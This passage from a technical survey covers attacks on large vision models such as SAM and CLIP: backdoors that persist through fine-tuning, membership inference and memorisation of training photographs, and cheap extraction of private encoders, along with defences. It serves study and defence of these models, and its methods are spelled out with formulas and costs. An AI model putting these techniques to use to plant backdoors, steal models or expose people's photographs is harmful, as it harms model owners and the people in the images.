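The detectors come from research on classifiers, where a trigger changes the answer for the whole image. In a street scene, a trigger may change only the labels of one car's pixels and leave hundreds of thousands of other pixels unaffected, so a single score for the whole image barely changes. Beatrix did better, at 0.66, against an attack that turned pavement into road, which affected a larger area.

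BADSEG can also make a backdoor harder to find by accident. In one version, the trigger works only on red cars, so a tester who came across it on a blue car would see a correct mask.

BadVSFM's backdoor in SAM 2 was just as hard to remove. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried five defences, including pruning, STRIP and fine-tuning, and the attack's success rate with click prompts stayed above 91% against each one.

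### Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning

Customers who download a model often fine-tune it on their own data, which might accidentally remove a backdoor. Three of the studies tested this by training the model for ten more passes on clean data amounting to 10% of the original set.

| Backdoor | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues, trigger placed at random | 93.0% | 7.7% |
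| Lan and colleagues, random relabelling | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Lan and colleagues, trigger near the car | 95.5% | 55.1% |
| BADSEG, car to road | 94.3% | 52.9% |
| BadVSFM on SAM 2, click | 93.0% | 97.8% |
| BadVSFM on SAM 2, box | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| BadVSFM on SAM 2, full mask | 48.3% | 44.1% |

Fine-tuning always helped against backdoors in the conventional segmenters, and it almost removed the simplest one. But when the clean data was only 1% the size of the original set, the success rates of all four conventional attacks stayed above 90%. In SAM 2, fine-tuning had no useful effect even with the larger amount of clean data, although BadVSFM's measure of success was stricter.

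A likely reason is that BadVSFM gives triggered frames features far from those of clean frames. Clean training images never have those features, so training on them does little to change the model's response to the trigger. In a conventional segmenter, the trigger shares more of the network with ordinary objects, so training on those objects disrupts the response to the trigger. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

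The tests also used clean data from the same datasets as the original training. A hospital might instead fine-tune SAM 2 on thousands of scans, with a new decoder. Replacing the decoder would probably not remove BadVSFM's backdoor, which is mostly in the encoder. LoRA leaves the downloaded weights unchanged, so it may well leave the backdoor in place too. Retraining every weight on a large set of new images has the best chance of removing it, but a customer able to do this would have less need for a downloaded model.

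The attacker's main obstacle is different at each point of entry:

| Point of entry | What the attacker needs | Does the backdoor survive further training? |
|---|---|---|
| Web images | Hundreds of images or more with suitable captions, in place before the developer downloads the collection | Not always, even when the customer trains only a new output layer |
| Tampered encoder | A customer who downloads the altered copy, and a guess at the customer's task | Yes, when the customer adds a classifier to the encoder |
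| Fine-tuned model for download | Data for the advertised task, modest computing power and a customer who trusts the upload | Yes for BadVSFM, in tests with small amounts of clean data; Guan and colleagues did not test it |
| Customer's fine-tuning data | A way to supply images with false masks, usually 5% to 20% of the set | Partly in conventional segmenters; Zhang, Tian and colleagues did not test it on SAM 2 |

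Downloading SAM 2 from Meta and checking the file's hash rules out a tampered copy of the official model. This check cannot detect tampering in a version that a stranger has fine-tuned for tumours or satellite images, because its weights are supposed to differ from Meta's.

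## What can a large vision model reveal about the people in its images?

A large vision model can reveal that a particular photograph was in its training set, and sometimes what a missing part of that photograph showed. The clearest demonstrations of both used encoders that the researchers trained themselves, with many passes over fairly small image collections. The evidence for CLIP is weaker. In the one experiment that suggested SAM can recognise celebrities, a separate model did the recognising. Photo owners can also use SAM's weaknesses to protect their pictures by adding perturbations to them, although this protection is easy to lose.

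### How a classifier gives away its training images

Membership inference shows only whether an image was in the training data, but even that can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain skin disease, anyone who learns that a man's photograph was in the training set also learns his diagnosis. Membership inference also has a legitimate use, as Liu, Qu and colleagues (2021) explain in *EncoderMI*. A photographer could use it to check whether a company had trained on her pictures without permission, though the result would carry no formal guarantee.

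Attacks on conventional classifiers exploit overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit its training examples more closely than new ones. A classifier might give the label "melanoma" a probability of 99% for a photograph it trained on and 85% for a similar photograph it has never seen. If $f_k(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to label $k$, the simplest attack guesses that image $x$ was in the training set when

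$$\max_k f_k(x)>\tau$$

To choose the threshold $\tau$, the attacker can train a similar classifier, called a shadow model, on his own images. He knows which images he used for training, so he can compare the shadow model's confidence on those with its confidence on the rest.

An image encoder outputs a list of features, with no labels or confidence scores. A single list gives no obvious sign of how well the encoder has learned the image, so someone who wants to identify the encoder's training images needs a signal other than confidence.

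### Comparing altered copies of the same image

EncoderMI gets that signal from contrastive learning, a method used to train many encoders. The developer makes altered copies of each training image by cropping it, flipping it or changing its colours, and trains the encoder to give copies of the same image similar features. An overfitted encoder produces more similar features for copies of a training image than for copies of a new one.

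The attacker makes ten altered copies $x_1,\dots,x_{10}$ of the image in question, gets their features from the encoder $\phi$, and compares every pair. Ten copies make 45 pairs, and the average similarity is

$$m(x)=\frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(\phi(x_i),\,\phi(x_j)\big)$$

A high average similarity suggests that the image was in the training data. In a more accurate version of the attack, a small neural network takes all 45 similarities as input. The attacker trains this network with a shadow encoder and needs only the target encoder's outputs, not its weights.

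Liu and colleagues trained each encoder on 10,000 images and tested the attack on those images and 10,000 others, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the attack's accuracy when the attacker knows the encoder's design, its training method and the kind of images it was trained on.

| Signal | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a classifier built on the encoder | 55.1% | 47.3% |
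| The encoder's features, treated as if they were confidences | 50.7% | 49.5% |
| Similarity between patches of one image | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| EncoderMI | 91.4% | 96.5% |

An attacker who knew none of these things still reached 86.2% on CIFAR-10 and 88.7% on Tiny-ImageNet, both collections of very small pictures.

These percentages overstate how useful the attack would be in a search of the web, where few of the candidate images are likely to be training images. On CIFAR-10, EncoderMI found 93.5% of the training images and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. If an attacker with the same error rates checked 10,000 photographs, of which 100 were in the training set, he would find about 94 of the 100 but also flag about 1,020 others. Only one in 12 of the flagged photographs would be a training image.

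The encoders were also trained under conditions that made memorisation unusually easy. Each was trained on its 10,000 images 1,600 times, whereas CLIP was trained on 400 million images. Liu and colleagues found that the attack became less accurate as they enlarged the training set.

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on CLIP itself, where it was 66% to 75% accurate. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training images, so they collected pictures from Google and Flickr using common search words such as "clock" and "bus" and treated them as probable training images. To get images that were certainly not in the training data, they joined pairs of photographs into single pictures.

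Those joined pictures make the comparison unreliable. If one half shows a clock and the other a bus, one random crop may contain mostly clock and another mostly bus. Their features will differ even if the encoder has memorised nothing, yet the attack counts such differences as evidence that the image was not in the training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that CLIP overfits, but an encoder with no memory of any image might have produced similar results. Running the same test on an encoder known not to have trained on any of the pictures would show whether it does.

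### Do better encoders leak more?

In *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that encoders leak more about their training images as their features improve. They trained encoders with three successive versions of MoCo, a contrastive method, making 2,000 passes over 20,000 images. They measured how useful the features were by classifying new images based on the training images with the most similar features.

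They compared EncoderMI with a simpler attack that feeds an image's features directly into a small network. Liu and colleagues had found such features useless. In this comparison, the attacker already had 2,000 of the real training images to learn from, which is a strong assumption for a private dataset. The table shows results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

| Encoder | MoCo version | Usefulness | EncoderMI | Features directly |
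|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 52.3% | 59.2% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 52.1% | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small | 1 | 41.6% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| ViT-Small | 2 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| ViT-Small | 3 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 78.8% |

The most useful encoders in the table leak a good deal, but leakage doesn't rise in step with usefulness. With ResNet-18, MoCo v3 leaked far more than MoCo v2 but was no more useful. With ViT-Small, MoCo v2 was 9 points more useful than MoCo v1 and leaked no more. A developer may therefore be able to choose a training method that gives good features without the worst leakage.

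Model size had a clearer effect. With the third version of MoCo on CIFAR-100, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the direct attack's accuracy from 75.5% to 95.3%.

Sun and colleagues then found a signal that needs no neural network, the length of the feature vector. For an image with features $v_1,\dots,v_n$, this is

$$\|v\|_2=\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_n^2}$$

The encoders tested tended to produce shorter vectors for training images than for new ones. The attacker measures the vector lengths for some images of each kind, fits a bell curve to each group, and assigns each image being tested to the group whose curve is higher at that image's vector length. With ResNet-50 and MoCo v3, this method was right 96.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 98.2% on Tiny-ImageNet.

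The method was less accurate on encoders that the MoCo developers had released. With the ordinary vector length, its accuracy was 68.8% for the second version of MoCo and 60.9% for the third. Even these figures may overstate the attack's success, because the training images came from ImageNet and the new ones from CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. A program could have told many training images from new ones by detecting which had been enlarged from a low resolution.

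The two membership studies also report conflicting results for EncoderMI. It was 91.4% accurate against the first version of MoCo in Liu and colleagues' tests, but no better than guessing in Sun and colleagues' tests. The later study used twice as many training images and trained the attack differently, but neither change obviously explains such a large gap. How much an encoder leaks may depend on training details that neither study isolated.

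### Recovering what a crop leaves out

Membership inference reveals only whether a photograph was in the training data. Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, asked whether an encoder can also reveal what a training photograph contained. They gave the encoder a patch of background, such as water, and tried to infer the object in the rest of the picture.

An encoder can guess correctly without remembering the photograph, because water often appears with ducks and boats. Meehan and colleagues therefore trained two encoders in the same way on separate parts of ImageNet. If both link a patch of water in a photograph to a swan, they may have learned that swans and water go together. If only the encoder trained on that photograph makes the link, it has probably memorised the photograph.

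For each photograph, they cut out the largest rectangle that avoided the boxes annotators had drawn around objects. They computed its features and looked for similar ones in a third part of ImageNet, which neither encoder had trained on. The most common label among the nearest matches was the guess, and closer agreement among the matches meant higher confidence. The "déjà vu score" is

$$\text{score}=\text{accuracy}_A-\text{accuracy}_B$$

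where encoder $A$ trained on the photographs and encoder $B$ did not. Each accuracy covers the 20% of photographs on which that encoder's matches agreed most. If $A$ gets 60% of its most confident guesses right and $B$ gets 30%, the score is 30%.

The effect was large for VICReg, a method that trains an encoder without labels to give similar features to different crops of an image. For the 1% of photographs with the most confident guesses, guesses made with the encoder trained on them were right nearly 95% of the time, out of 1,000 possible labels. After 1,000 training passes, the guess was right only with the encoder trained on the photograph in more than 15% of cases. It was right only with the encoder not trained on the photograph in fewer than 5%, presumably by luck. Meehan and colleagues conclude that the encoder had memorised at least 10% of its training set.

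Some matches showed that the encoder had kept details that the labels don't record. ImageNet gives European and American badgers the same label, but when the hidden object was a badger of either species, the nearest matches were badgers of that species. Meehan and colleagues also trained an image generator to turn features back into pictures. From a patch of water, it produced an image closely resembling the original photograph of a black swan.

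The attacker needs an exact crop of a training image, so this isn't a general method for extracting people's photographs. He might have such a crop if someone had cut a person out of a published picture. Meehan and colleagues used a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, so they did not test whether an encoder can reveal a face. They also took features from a small final network that developers usually remove before using an encoder. Without that network, the score was much lower, but they could still reconstruct some training images.

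Learning without labels does not always increase memorisation. BYOL, a label-free method, scored 8.0%, slightly less than the 8.9% for an ordinary classifier. Two other label-free methods, VICReg and Barlow Twins, both scored above 30%.

### Model size, training length and dataset size

Meehan and colleagues found that larger models memorised more. The trend was stronger for convolutional networks than for vision transformers, the type of network in SAM and DINOv2.

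Longer training also made memorisation worse. With 300,000 images, VICReg's memorisation score rose from under 10% after 250 passes through the data to more than 30% after 1,000. A standard check for overfitting is to compare a simple classifier's accuracy on training and test images. That gap hardly changed in the same period, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the memorisation.

Enlarging the dataset from 100,000 to 500,000 images had almost no effect on the score. However, Meehan and colleagues kept the number of passes at 1,000, so they repeated each image as often in the large set as in the small one. Developers who train on hundreds of millions of web images rarely make anywhere near 1,000 passes, and fewer repeats should mean less memorisation.

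It is hard to test released models this way because training a second encoder on similar images would cost too much. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) replaced the second encoder with simpler estimates of how often backgrounds and objects occur together. They found that open-source models typically memorised less overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data. This supports the idea that more data can reduce memorisation, but a model with low average memorisation can still have memorised individual photographs well.

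A related test applies to models that learn from captions, such as CLIP. In *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) used the caption of a training photograph to retrieve similar pictures from a public collection. They counted how many objects from the photograph appeared in the retrieved pictures, and compared the result with that of a model that had not trained on that photograph. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes that the models remembered objects the caption did not mention. For example, a model might link the caption "my birthday" to the wheelchair in the picture.

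Measures of memorisation do not always agree. *Captured by Captions* (2025) points out that counting objects misses other things a model may remember, such as how they are arranged. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compared its own measure with the déjà vu test. The déjà vu test gave much higher scores to masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, than to other encoders. The paper's own measure did not show the same jump, probably because filling in gaps teaches a model to link parts of the background with objects, and the déjà vu test measures that link. Meta started SAM's image encoder from a masked autoencoder, so a high déjà vu score for SAM would need a second measure to confirm it.

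### What is known about SAM's training images

Meta took more care with SAM's training images than developers usually take with images from the web. According to *Segment Anything*, the paper that introduced SAM, Meta licensed the 11 million photographs in SA-1B from a company that works directly with photographers, and blurred faces and number plates in the images it released.

A licence allows Meta to use a photograph, but the passers-by in it have not necessarily all agreed to appear in a training set. Blurring hides a face, but clothing, a tattoo, a house or a companion can still identify someone. Blurring gives people some protection from those who download the dataset, but it limits what SAM could have memorised only if Meta trained the model on the blurred copies.

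An attacker gains little from membership inference against the original SAM, because anyone can look through its training set, SA-1B, to see whether it contains a particular photograph. An attacker has much more to learn from using it on CLIP, whose training set is unpublished.

Membership attacks pose a greater privacy risk for a private model that a hospital makes by fine-tuning SAM on its patients' scans, because the dataset is small, the hospital may train on it for many passes, and each image is sensitive. The encoder attacks described above may not work on such a model, however. None of the experiments attacked SAM or a medical version of it, and SAM learned to match masks rather than to give altered copies of an image similar features.

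A mask could also reveal whether a patient's scan was in the training data. If the model overfits, its masks should match the radiologist's outlines more closely on training scans than on new ones. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune SAM on scans from half of a hospital's patients and compare its accuracy on the two halves. Both halves should come from the same scanners and period. Otherwise the test could repeat the mistake in the CLIP experiment and measure differences between the images instead of what the model memorized.

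### Does SAM recognise celebrities?

SAM might also help someone find or follow people who never appeared in its training data. SAM 2 can track a person through a video from a single click, without needing to identify them. Recognising a named person is a separate ability, and Jankowski and colleagues tested whether SAM has it.

They chose 16 celebrities, eight men and eight women, from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. In each trial they arranged nine faces in a 3 × 3 grid and typed the name of one of the people shown. They recorded which faces the system selected and repeated the trials with the faces in different positions. Precision is the share of selected faces that belonged to the named person, and recall is how often the system selected the right face. Random selection would give a precision of one in nine, or 11.1%. The table shows some of the results.

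| Name typed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Burrell | 34.3% | 80.6% |
| Prince William | 32.5% | 68.0% |
| Britney Spears | 23.2% | 96.6% |
| Angelina Jolie | 22.9% | 73.4% |
| Madonna | 11.2% | 99.7% |
| Keanu Reeves | 4.0% | 8.7% |

Jankowski and colleagues conclude that the model has some undesirable knowledge of celebrities' faces. The system did better than chance for several names, with the highest precision for Prince William and Paul Burrell, a former royal butler. But it selected nearly every face for Madonna and did worse than chance for Keanu Reeves.

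Most of that success doesn't require recognizing anyone's face, because a system could do well just by guessing from the name whether to look for a man or a woman. On average, a grid contains the named person and 3.7 others of the same sex, so selecting everyone of that sex would give a precision of about 21% and a recall of 100%. Precision for Britney Spears and Angelina Jolie was only slightly higher. The results for Prince William and Paul Burrell are harder to explain this way, although age, hair or clothing may have helped. Jankowski and colleagues did not run a control with prompts such as "a man" or "a blonde woman", which would have shown how much these cues contribute.

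The test also provides very little evidence about SAM. As in their attack tests, Jankowski and colleagues used LangSAM, in which the detector Grounding DINO turns the typed words into boxes for SAM. The detector chooses the faces, and SAM only outlines them. SAM never receives the name, so any knowledge linking a name to a face must be in Grounding DINO. Jankowski and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may be the source of the biases, and they defend testing the combined system because people use it that way. That is a fair reason to worry about LangSAM, but replacing SAM with another segmenter would not change which faces it chooses.

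SAM 3 would suit this test better because it accepts text phrases directly. For the older models, a researcher could check whether SAM's features for two photographs of the same stranger are more alike than those for photographs of two similar-looking people. If so, the features could help someone match faces even if the model couldn't name anyone.

### Using perturbations to protect a photograph

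Croce and Hein suggested using the attacks that make SAM miss objects to protect photographs. An owner would add a perturbation to a picture before posting it, so that an editing program built on SAM could not cut out the people in it.

*Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* has a different aim. Its method does not stop anyone from editing a photograph but makes the edits easy to find. The owner adds a perturbation that makes SAM give every pixel nearly the same score $C$:

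$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 16/255}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i(x+\delta,p)-C\big)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is SAM's score for pixel $i$, $n$ is the number of pixels and $p$ is a click in the corner of the image. SAM treats the protected photograph as blank, though it looks normal to a person. If a forger later pastes in a face, the new pixels lack the perturbation, so their scores stand out.

Edges and textures are the hardest parts of an image to hide from SAM, so the method concentrates its changes in fine detail and uses additional loss terms to preserve the image's broad structure. The limit on these changes, 16/255, is twice the usual one.

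The researchers protected photographs, edited them with five AI tools and measured how well the detected area matched the edited one. The average IoU was between 0.938 and 0.958, about the same as for EditGuard, which hides a watermark in the image. Detectors that only examine an image after the edit had an IoU of at most 0.575. On six older collections of edited photographs, the new method scored only 0.27 to 0.74, though it beat EditGuard on five of them.

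The protection survived random degradation of the images, with the IoU falling only from 0.955 to 0.931. A forger who knows the method would be harder to stop, because it has no secret key and both its code and SAM's weights are public. He could edit the photograph and then run the same procedure on the edited version, which should make the whole image look blank to SAM again. He could also have an image generator redraw the whole picture, which would probably remove the perturbation everywhere. The owner might then notice that the protection was gone but could not tell which part the forger had changed.

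Perturbations that try to block segmentation have further weaknesses. Editors can use other software or trace an outline by hand, and Croce and Hein's pattern for SAM had little effect on SEEM, a segmenter with a different encoder. A photograph protected with DarkSAM, which defeats the original SAM, would also have had much less protection once SAM 2 came out. The owner can make a new perturbation for each new model, but cannot add it to copies that other people have already downloaded.

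## Can a private vision model be copied by querying it?

An attacker can copy much of a private image encoder by sending it ordinary photographs and training a second model to reproduce the features it returns. *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) copied a commercial encoder this way for $16 in query fees. Classifiers built on the copy were nearly as accurate as those built on the original, though the tests covered only simple tasks. This threatens closed encoders and private models fine-tuned from public ones, but not SAM, DINOv2 or CLIP themselves, whose weights are already public. Providers can distort the features a model returns or hide a watermark in the model, but distortion usually harms paying customers too, and copying removed most of the watermark in one test.

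### Copying a classifier

Model extraction is easiest to understand for a very small classifier. Suppose a service takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and returns the probability

$$p=\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the attacker wants the secret weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. Since $\log\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$, each answer gives one equation, and three queries are enough. If (0, 0) returns 0.50, then $b$ is 0. If (1, 0) returns 0.73 and (0, 1) returns 0.88, then $w_1$ is 1 and $w_2$ is 2. The early attacks that Liu and colleagues describe targeted models of about this kind, along with decision trees and simple neural networks.

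A deep network has too many weights for this, so the attacker imitates its behaviour instead. The attacker sends it images, records the label or probabilities it returns for each one, and trains another network on the results. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes attacks that query the model with artificial images, generated to make the copy and the original disagree as much as possible. However, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *BESA*, consider the best-known attacks of this type impractical because they need so many queries.

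### Why features give away more than labels

A label from a list of ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while an encoder may return 512 or 2,048 numbers for the same image. The label also depends on the classifier's task. A classifier of animals and vehicles has to label a photograph of a house number as a "truck" or a "frog", which reveals little about how the classifier works, whereas an encoder's features describe the digits, colours and edges.

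*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) compared copies trained on the target's labels with copies trained on its features. The target was an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, plus a classifier built on the encoder. When the queries were CIFAR-10 images, the copy trained on labels gave the same label as the original for 71.2% of test images, and the copy trained on features did so for 78.5%. When the queries were photographs of house numbers, the figures were 19.2% and 50.7%.

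Some of the second gap comes from how the copies were tested. Sha and colleagues scored a copied encoder by adding an output layer and training that layer for the task, while the copied classifier was trained only on the answers to the attacker's queries. The comparison is still realistic, because someone who steals an encoder will usually have labelled images for their own task.

### How StolenEncoder works

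In 2021, Jia and two colleagues called the theft of encoders largely unexplored. All three helped develop StolenEncoder, which needs no labelled images and no knowledge of the target encoder's design or training data.

The attacker first collects some photographs, sends each one to the service once, and saves the features it returns. He then trains a new encoder, starting from random weights, to return the same features. A few thousand photographs are too few for this to work well, so he also trains the copy on flipped, recoloured or greyscale versions of them.

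He could query the service about the altered versions too, but he would have to pay for every answer. StolenEncoder avoids this expense because an encoder trained by contrastive learning already gives altered versions of an image similar features, so the saved features of the original photograph will do for all of them. If $\phi$ is the target, $\psi$ the copy, $D$ the set of photographs and $A(x)$ a randomly altered version of photograph $x$, the attacker minimises

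$$\min_{\psi}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(\|\phi(x)-\psi(x)\|_2+20\,\|\phi(x)-\psi(A(x))\|_2\Big)$$

The target appears only as $\phi(x)$, which the attacker has already saved.

The table shows how much each part of the method contributes. The target is an encoder that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker has 2,500 other photographs, and the test is to classify traffic signs.

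| Encoder | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 80.67% |
| Attacker's own, pretrained on the 2,500 photographs | 0 | 71.40% |
| Copy trained without altered versions | 2,500 | 51.50% |
| Copy with a query for every altered version | 252,500 | 79.11% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.17% |

Reusing the saved features cut the number of queries by 99% without any loss of accuracy. In the second row, the copy reached 98% of the original's accuracy, but an attacker who sent no queries would have reached 89%. Querying the model improved the copy's accuracy by about 8 points.

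### What a copy costs and how good it is

Liu and colleagues also copied encoders in real use, including CLIP and an encoder that Clarifai sold as a service. They copied CLIP using 113,000 photographs, less than 0.03% of the number OpenAI had trained it on. Training the copy took 54 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 256,000 card-hours for the original, although the cards were different. Copying Clarifai's encoder took 5,000 photographs and about six minutes of training. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers built on each encoder.

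| Task | CLIP | Copy of CLIP | Clarifai | Copy of Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.66% | 96.56% | 97.39% | 97.04% |
| Clothing | 90.37% | 84.75% | 89.57% | 88.15% |
| House numbers | 70.87% | 71.27% | 67.21% | 68.42% |
| Traffic signs | 80.46% | 74.50% | 61.00% | 58.16% |

Using Clarifai's service to train and test the four classifiers cost $931.60, at $3.20 per thousand images. Copying the encoder cost $16, so an attacker would save money even on a single project.

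These four tasks are a narrow test of an encoder trained on 400 million images. They do not show whether the copy of CLIP can match photographs with sentences or recognise thousands of kinds of object. The results for CLIP and Clarifai also lack a baseline for an attacker who sends no queries, so it is unclear how much of the copies' accuracy came from querying the models.

Sha and colleagues' attack, Cont-Steal, makes fuller use of each answer. It pulls the copy's features for a photograph towards the original's features for that photograph, and also pushes them away from the features of other photographs. When they compared attacks on CIFAR-10 using queries from another dataset, the copy agreed with the original 82.9% of the time with Cont-Steal and 76.6% with StolenEncoder.

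The attack reportedly costs about $12, compared with $55 to $61 for training the encoder from scratch. About $10 of that pays for 10,000 queries. But the attack's algorithm queries the original encoder with newly altered images in every training pass, so 10,000 images and 100 passes would require a million queries and cost $1,000. The attack is cheap only if the attacker saves the encoder's answers and reuses them.

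### What is left to steal from a model like SAM

A company that fine-tunes SAM on its own medical scans has a model worth stealing, because the radiologists' outlines used to train it are expensive. How easily an attacker could copy the model depends on what the company's service returns for each query.

Meta's design allows the mask decoder to run in the customer's web browser. If a company does this, it has to send every customer the decoder's weights and the encoder's features, which are about a million numbers per image. An attacker would then need to copy only the encoder, and could start from the public SAM instead of random weights.

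If the service returns only masks, the attacker could use them as training data to fine-tune the public SAM. A mask contains far more information than a label, though most of its pixels match their neighbours. The attacker would benefit from the radiologists' work while paying only for the queries. Liu and colleagues and Sha and colleagues tested only encoders and classifiers, so their results do not show how many masks the attacker would need. To find out, a researcher could fine-tune SAM on private scans, train a second SAM on the masks the first produces for public scans, and compare the two on new patients.

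SAM's encoder may also be harder to imitate than CLIP's. Using one set of query images, Cont-Steal reached 90.5% agreement with CLIP but only 62.4% with a masked autoencoder, the kind of model Meta used to initialize SAM's encoder. The gap might arise because masked autoencoder training, unlike contrastive learning, does not reward a model for producing similar features for altered versions of an image. However, the test covered only one masked autoencoder and one classification task.

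### Using the copy to attack the original

An attacker can compute gradients on a copy, which a closed service does not provide. He can then create adversarial examples on the copy and send them to the original. He can also use the copy to prepare other attacks, among which Wang and Luan list recovering training data.

Sha and colleagues tested adversarial examples on a classifier with a clean accuracy of about 73%. They computed the examples on a copy made with Cont-Steal and, for comparison, on an unrelated network trained on house numbers.

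| Method | Accuracy, examples from the copy | Accuracy, examples from the unrelated network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 13.1% | 19.4% |
| PGD | 20.3% | 24.6% |

The copy improved the attack by only 4 to 6 points over an unrelated network, which was already so effective that it left little room for improvement. A test with smaller perturbations would better show how much a copy helps. An attacker targeting a private version of SAM may not need a copy at all, because attacks built on the public model often transfer to lightly fine-tuned versions.

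### Distorting the answers

A provider can try to return features that are good enough for customers but too poor to train a copy. Liu and colleagues tested three ways to do this: setting all but the largest features to zero, rounding the features, and "poisoning" them. In poisoning, the provider trains its own imitation of the thief's copy and shifts the features it returns in the direction that would most mislead that imitation. The table shows accuracy on traffic signs for the encoder trained on CIFAR-10.

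| What the provider does | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.67% | 79.43% |
| Keeps the 50 largest of 512 features | 72.57% | 74.48% |
| Rounds features to one decimal place | 72.87% | 77.05% |
| Poisons features slightly | 82.43% | 71.12% |
| Poisons features heavily | 56.92% | 40.27% |

The first two methods hurt customers more than they hurt the attacker. Liu and colleagues conclude that poisoning is also insufficient, but slight poisoning worked better in this test than their conclusion suggests. It lowered the copy's score to 71.12%, about what the attacker could reach without any queries, without hurting customers. The same amount of poisoning barely affected the copy of another encoder, whose score fell from 74.57% to 73.70%. The provider in these tests also knew the attacker's training settings, which a real provider would not.

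An attacker may also be able to undo the distortion. In BESA, an attack by Ren and colleagues, the attacker trains his own encoders, applies likely defences to them, and then trains one network to recognise the defence and another to restore the clean features. On ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, BESA raised the accuracy of a copy made with StolenEncoder by about 5 to 8 percentage points against single defences. The largest reported gain was 24.63 points, on handwritten digits with a weaker attack. In the same ImageNette test, BESA still added about 6 to 9 points when the provider used a defence it had not trained on. Ren and colleagues do not list the copies' accuracy without any defence beside these scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost accuracy BESA recovered.

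A provider could instead look for suspicious customers. Ren and colleagues observe that a thief's varied photographs produce features spread over much more of the possible range than those of a customer with one task. In their defence, the provider can worsen the answers only for accounts with an abnormally wide spread. Deciding what counts as abnormal is difficult, since a photo library also has varied pictures. Counting queries would not have caught the Clarifai theft, which took 5,000 queries, while the four honest classifiers needed about 291,000.

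### Proving that a model is a copy

Many providers forbid customers to train copies on their models' answers, according to *Securing AI Systems* (2025). To enforce such terms, a provider has to show that a rival's model came from its own. A provider can watermark its model by adding a quirk, such as an odd response to a secret trigger, that it hopes to find again in a stolen copy, although this does not prevent the theft.

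Sha and colleagues used the *BadEncoder* backdoor as a watermark. The watermarked encoder gave the planted response to at least 99.8% of images with the trigger. In copies made with Cont-Steal, the rate was between 3.4% and 30.3%, compared with about 10% for models without the watermark. The copies probably never learned the response because the thief's photographs did not contain the trigger. SSLGuard, another watermark for encoders, is designed to carry over into copies. Sha and colleagues did not test it, and Ren and colleagues argue that extraction still threatens such watermarks because they are unrelated to the encoder's normal function.

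Watermarks work better against someone who has the weights and breaks the licence. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *RandMark*, fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 so that a small decoder could read a 32-bit message from the features of each of 1,000 secret images. An image counts as a match if at most 5 bits are wrong. If an unrelated model's bits were coin tosses, the chance of a match would be

$$\sum_{j=0}^{5}\binom{32}{j}\frac{1}{2^{32}}\approx 0.00006$$

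or about 1 in 18,000. After retraining all of DINOv2's layers, they still found a match for 87% of the images when the new task was classification and 75% when it was segmentation. Two older methods designed for classifiers found at most 2.1%. Unrelated models produced no matches. Chistyakova and Pautov (2025), in *ActiveMark*, had earlier marked only a few layers and also report that the mark survives fine-tuning. RandMark's tests cover fine-tuned and pruned models, not copies trained from queries. A thief who never sends the secret images may well lose this mark too.

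Another kind of test needs no watermark and measures how closely a suspect encoder's features resemble the original's. On one such measure, Sha and colleagues found a similarity of 0.41 for a stolen copy and 0.11 for an independent encoder. After they fine-tuned the copy, its similarity fell to 0.17, which is too close to the independent encoder's score to prove theft. The test could also wrongly identify private versions of SAM as copies of each other, because two companies that fine-tune the public model separately may end up with similar encoders.

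## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The best-supported defence against altered images is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images they have altered to fool it. It has produced large image classifiers that keep most of their accuracy under strong attack, but it multiplies the computation needed for training. Researchers working on SAM have therefore tried methods that need less computation. Some recover part of the accuracy lost to attacks, but they usually reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers have tested few of these methods against an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it. No defence tried on SAM 3 comes close to restoring its normal performance.

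### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the most harmful altered version of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The maximisation inside the brackets is an attack on the current weights, and the minimisation outside is the training. For each batch of images, developers run several steps of PGD to find harmful perturbations, then update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. They need a new attack for the next batch because the weights have changed.

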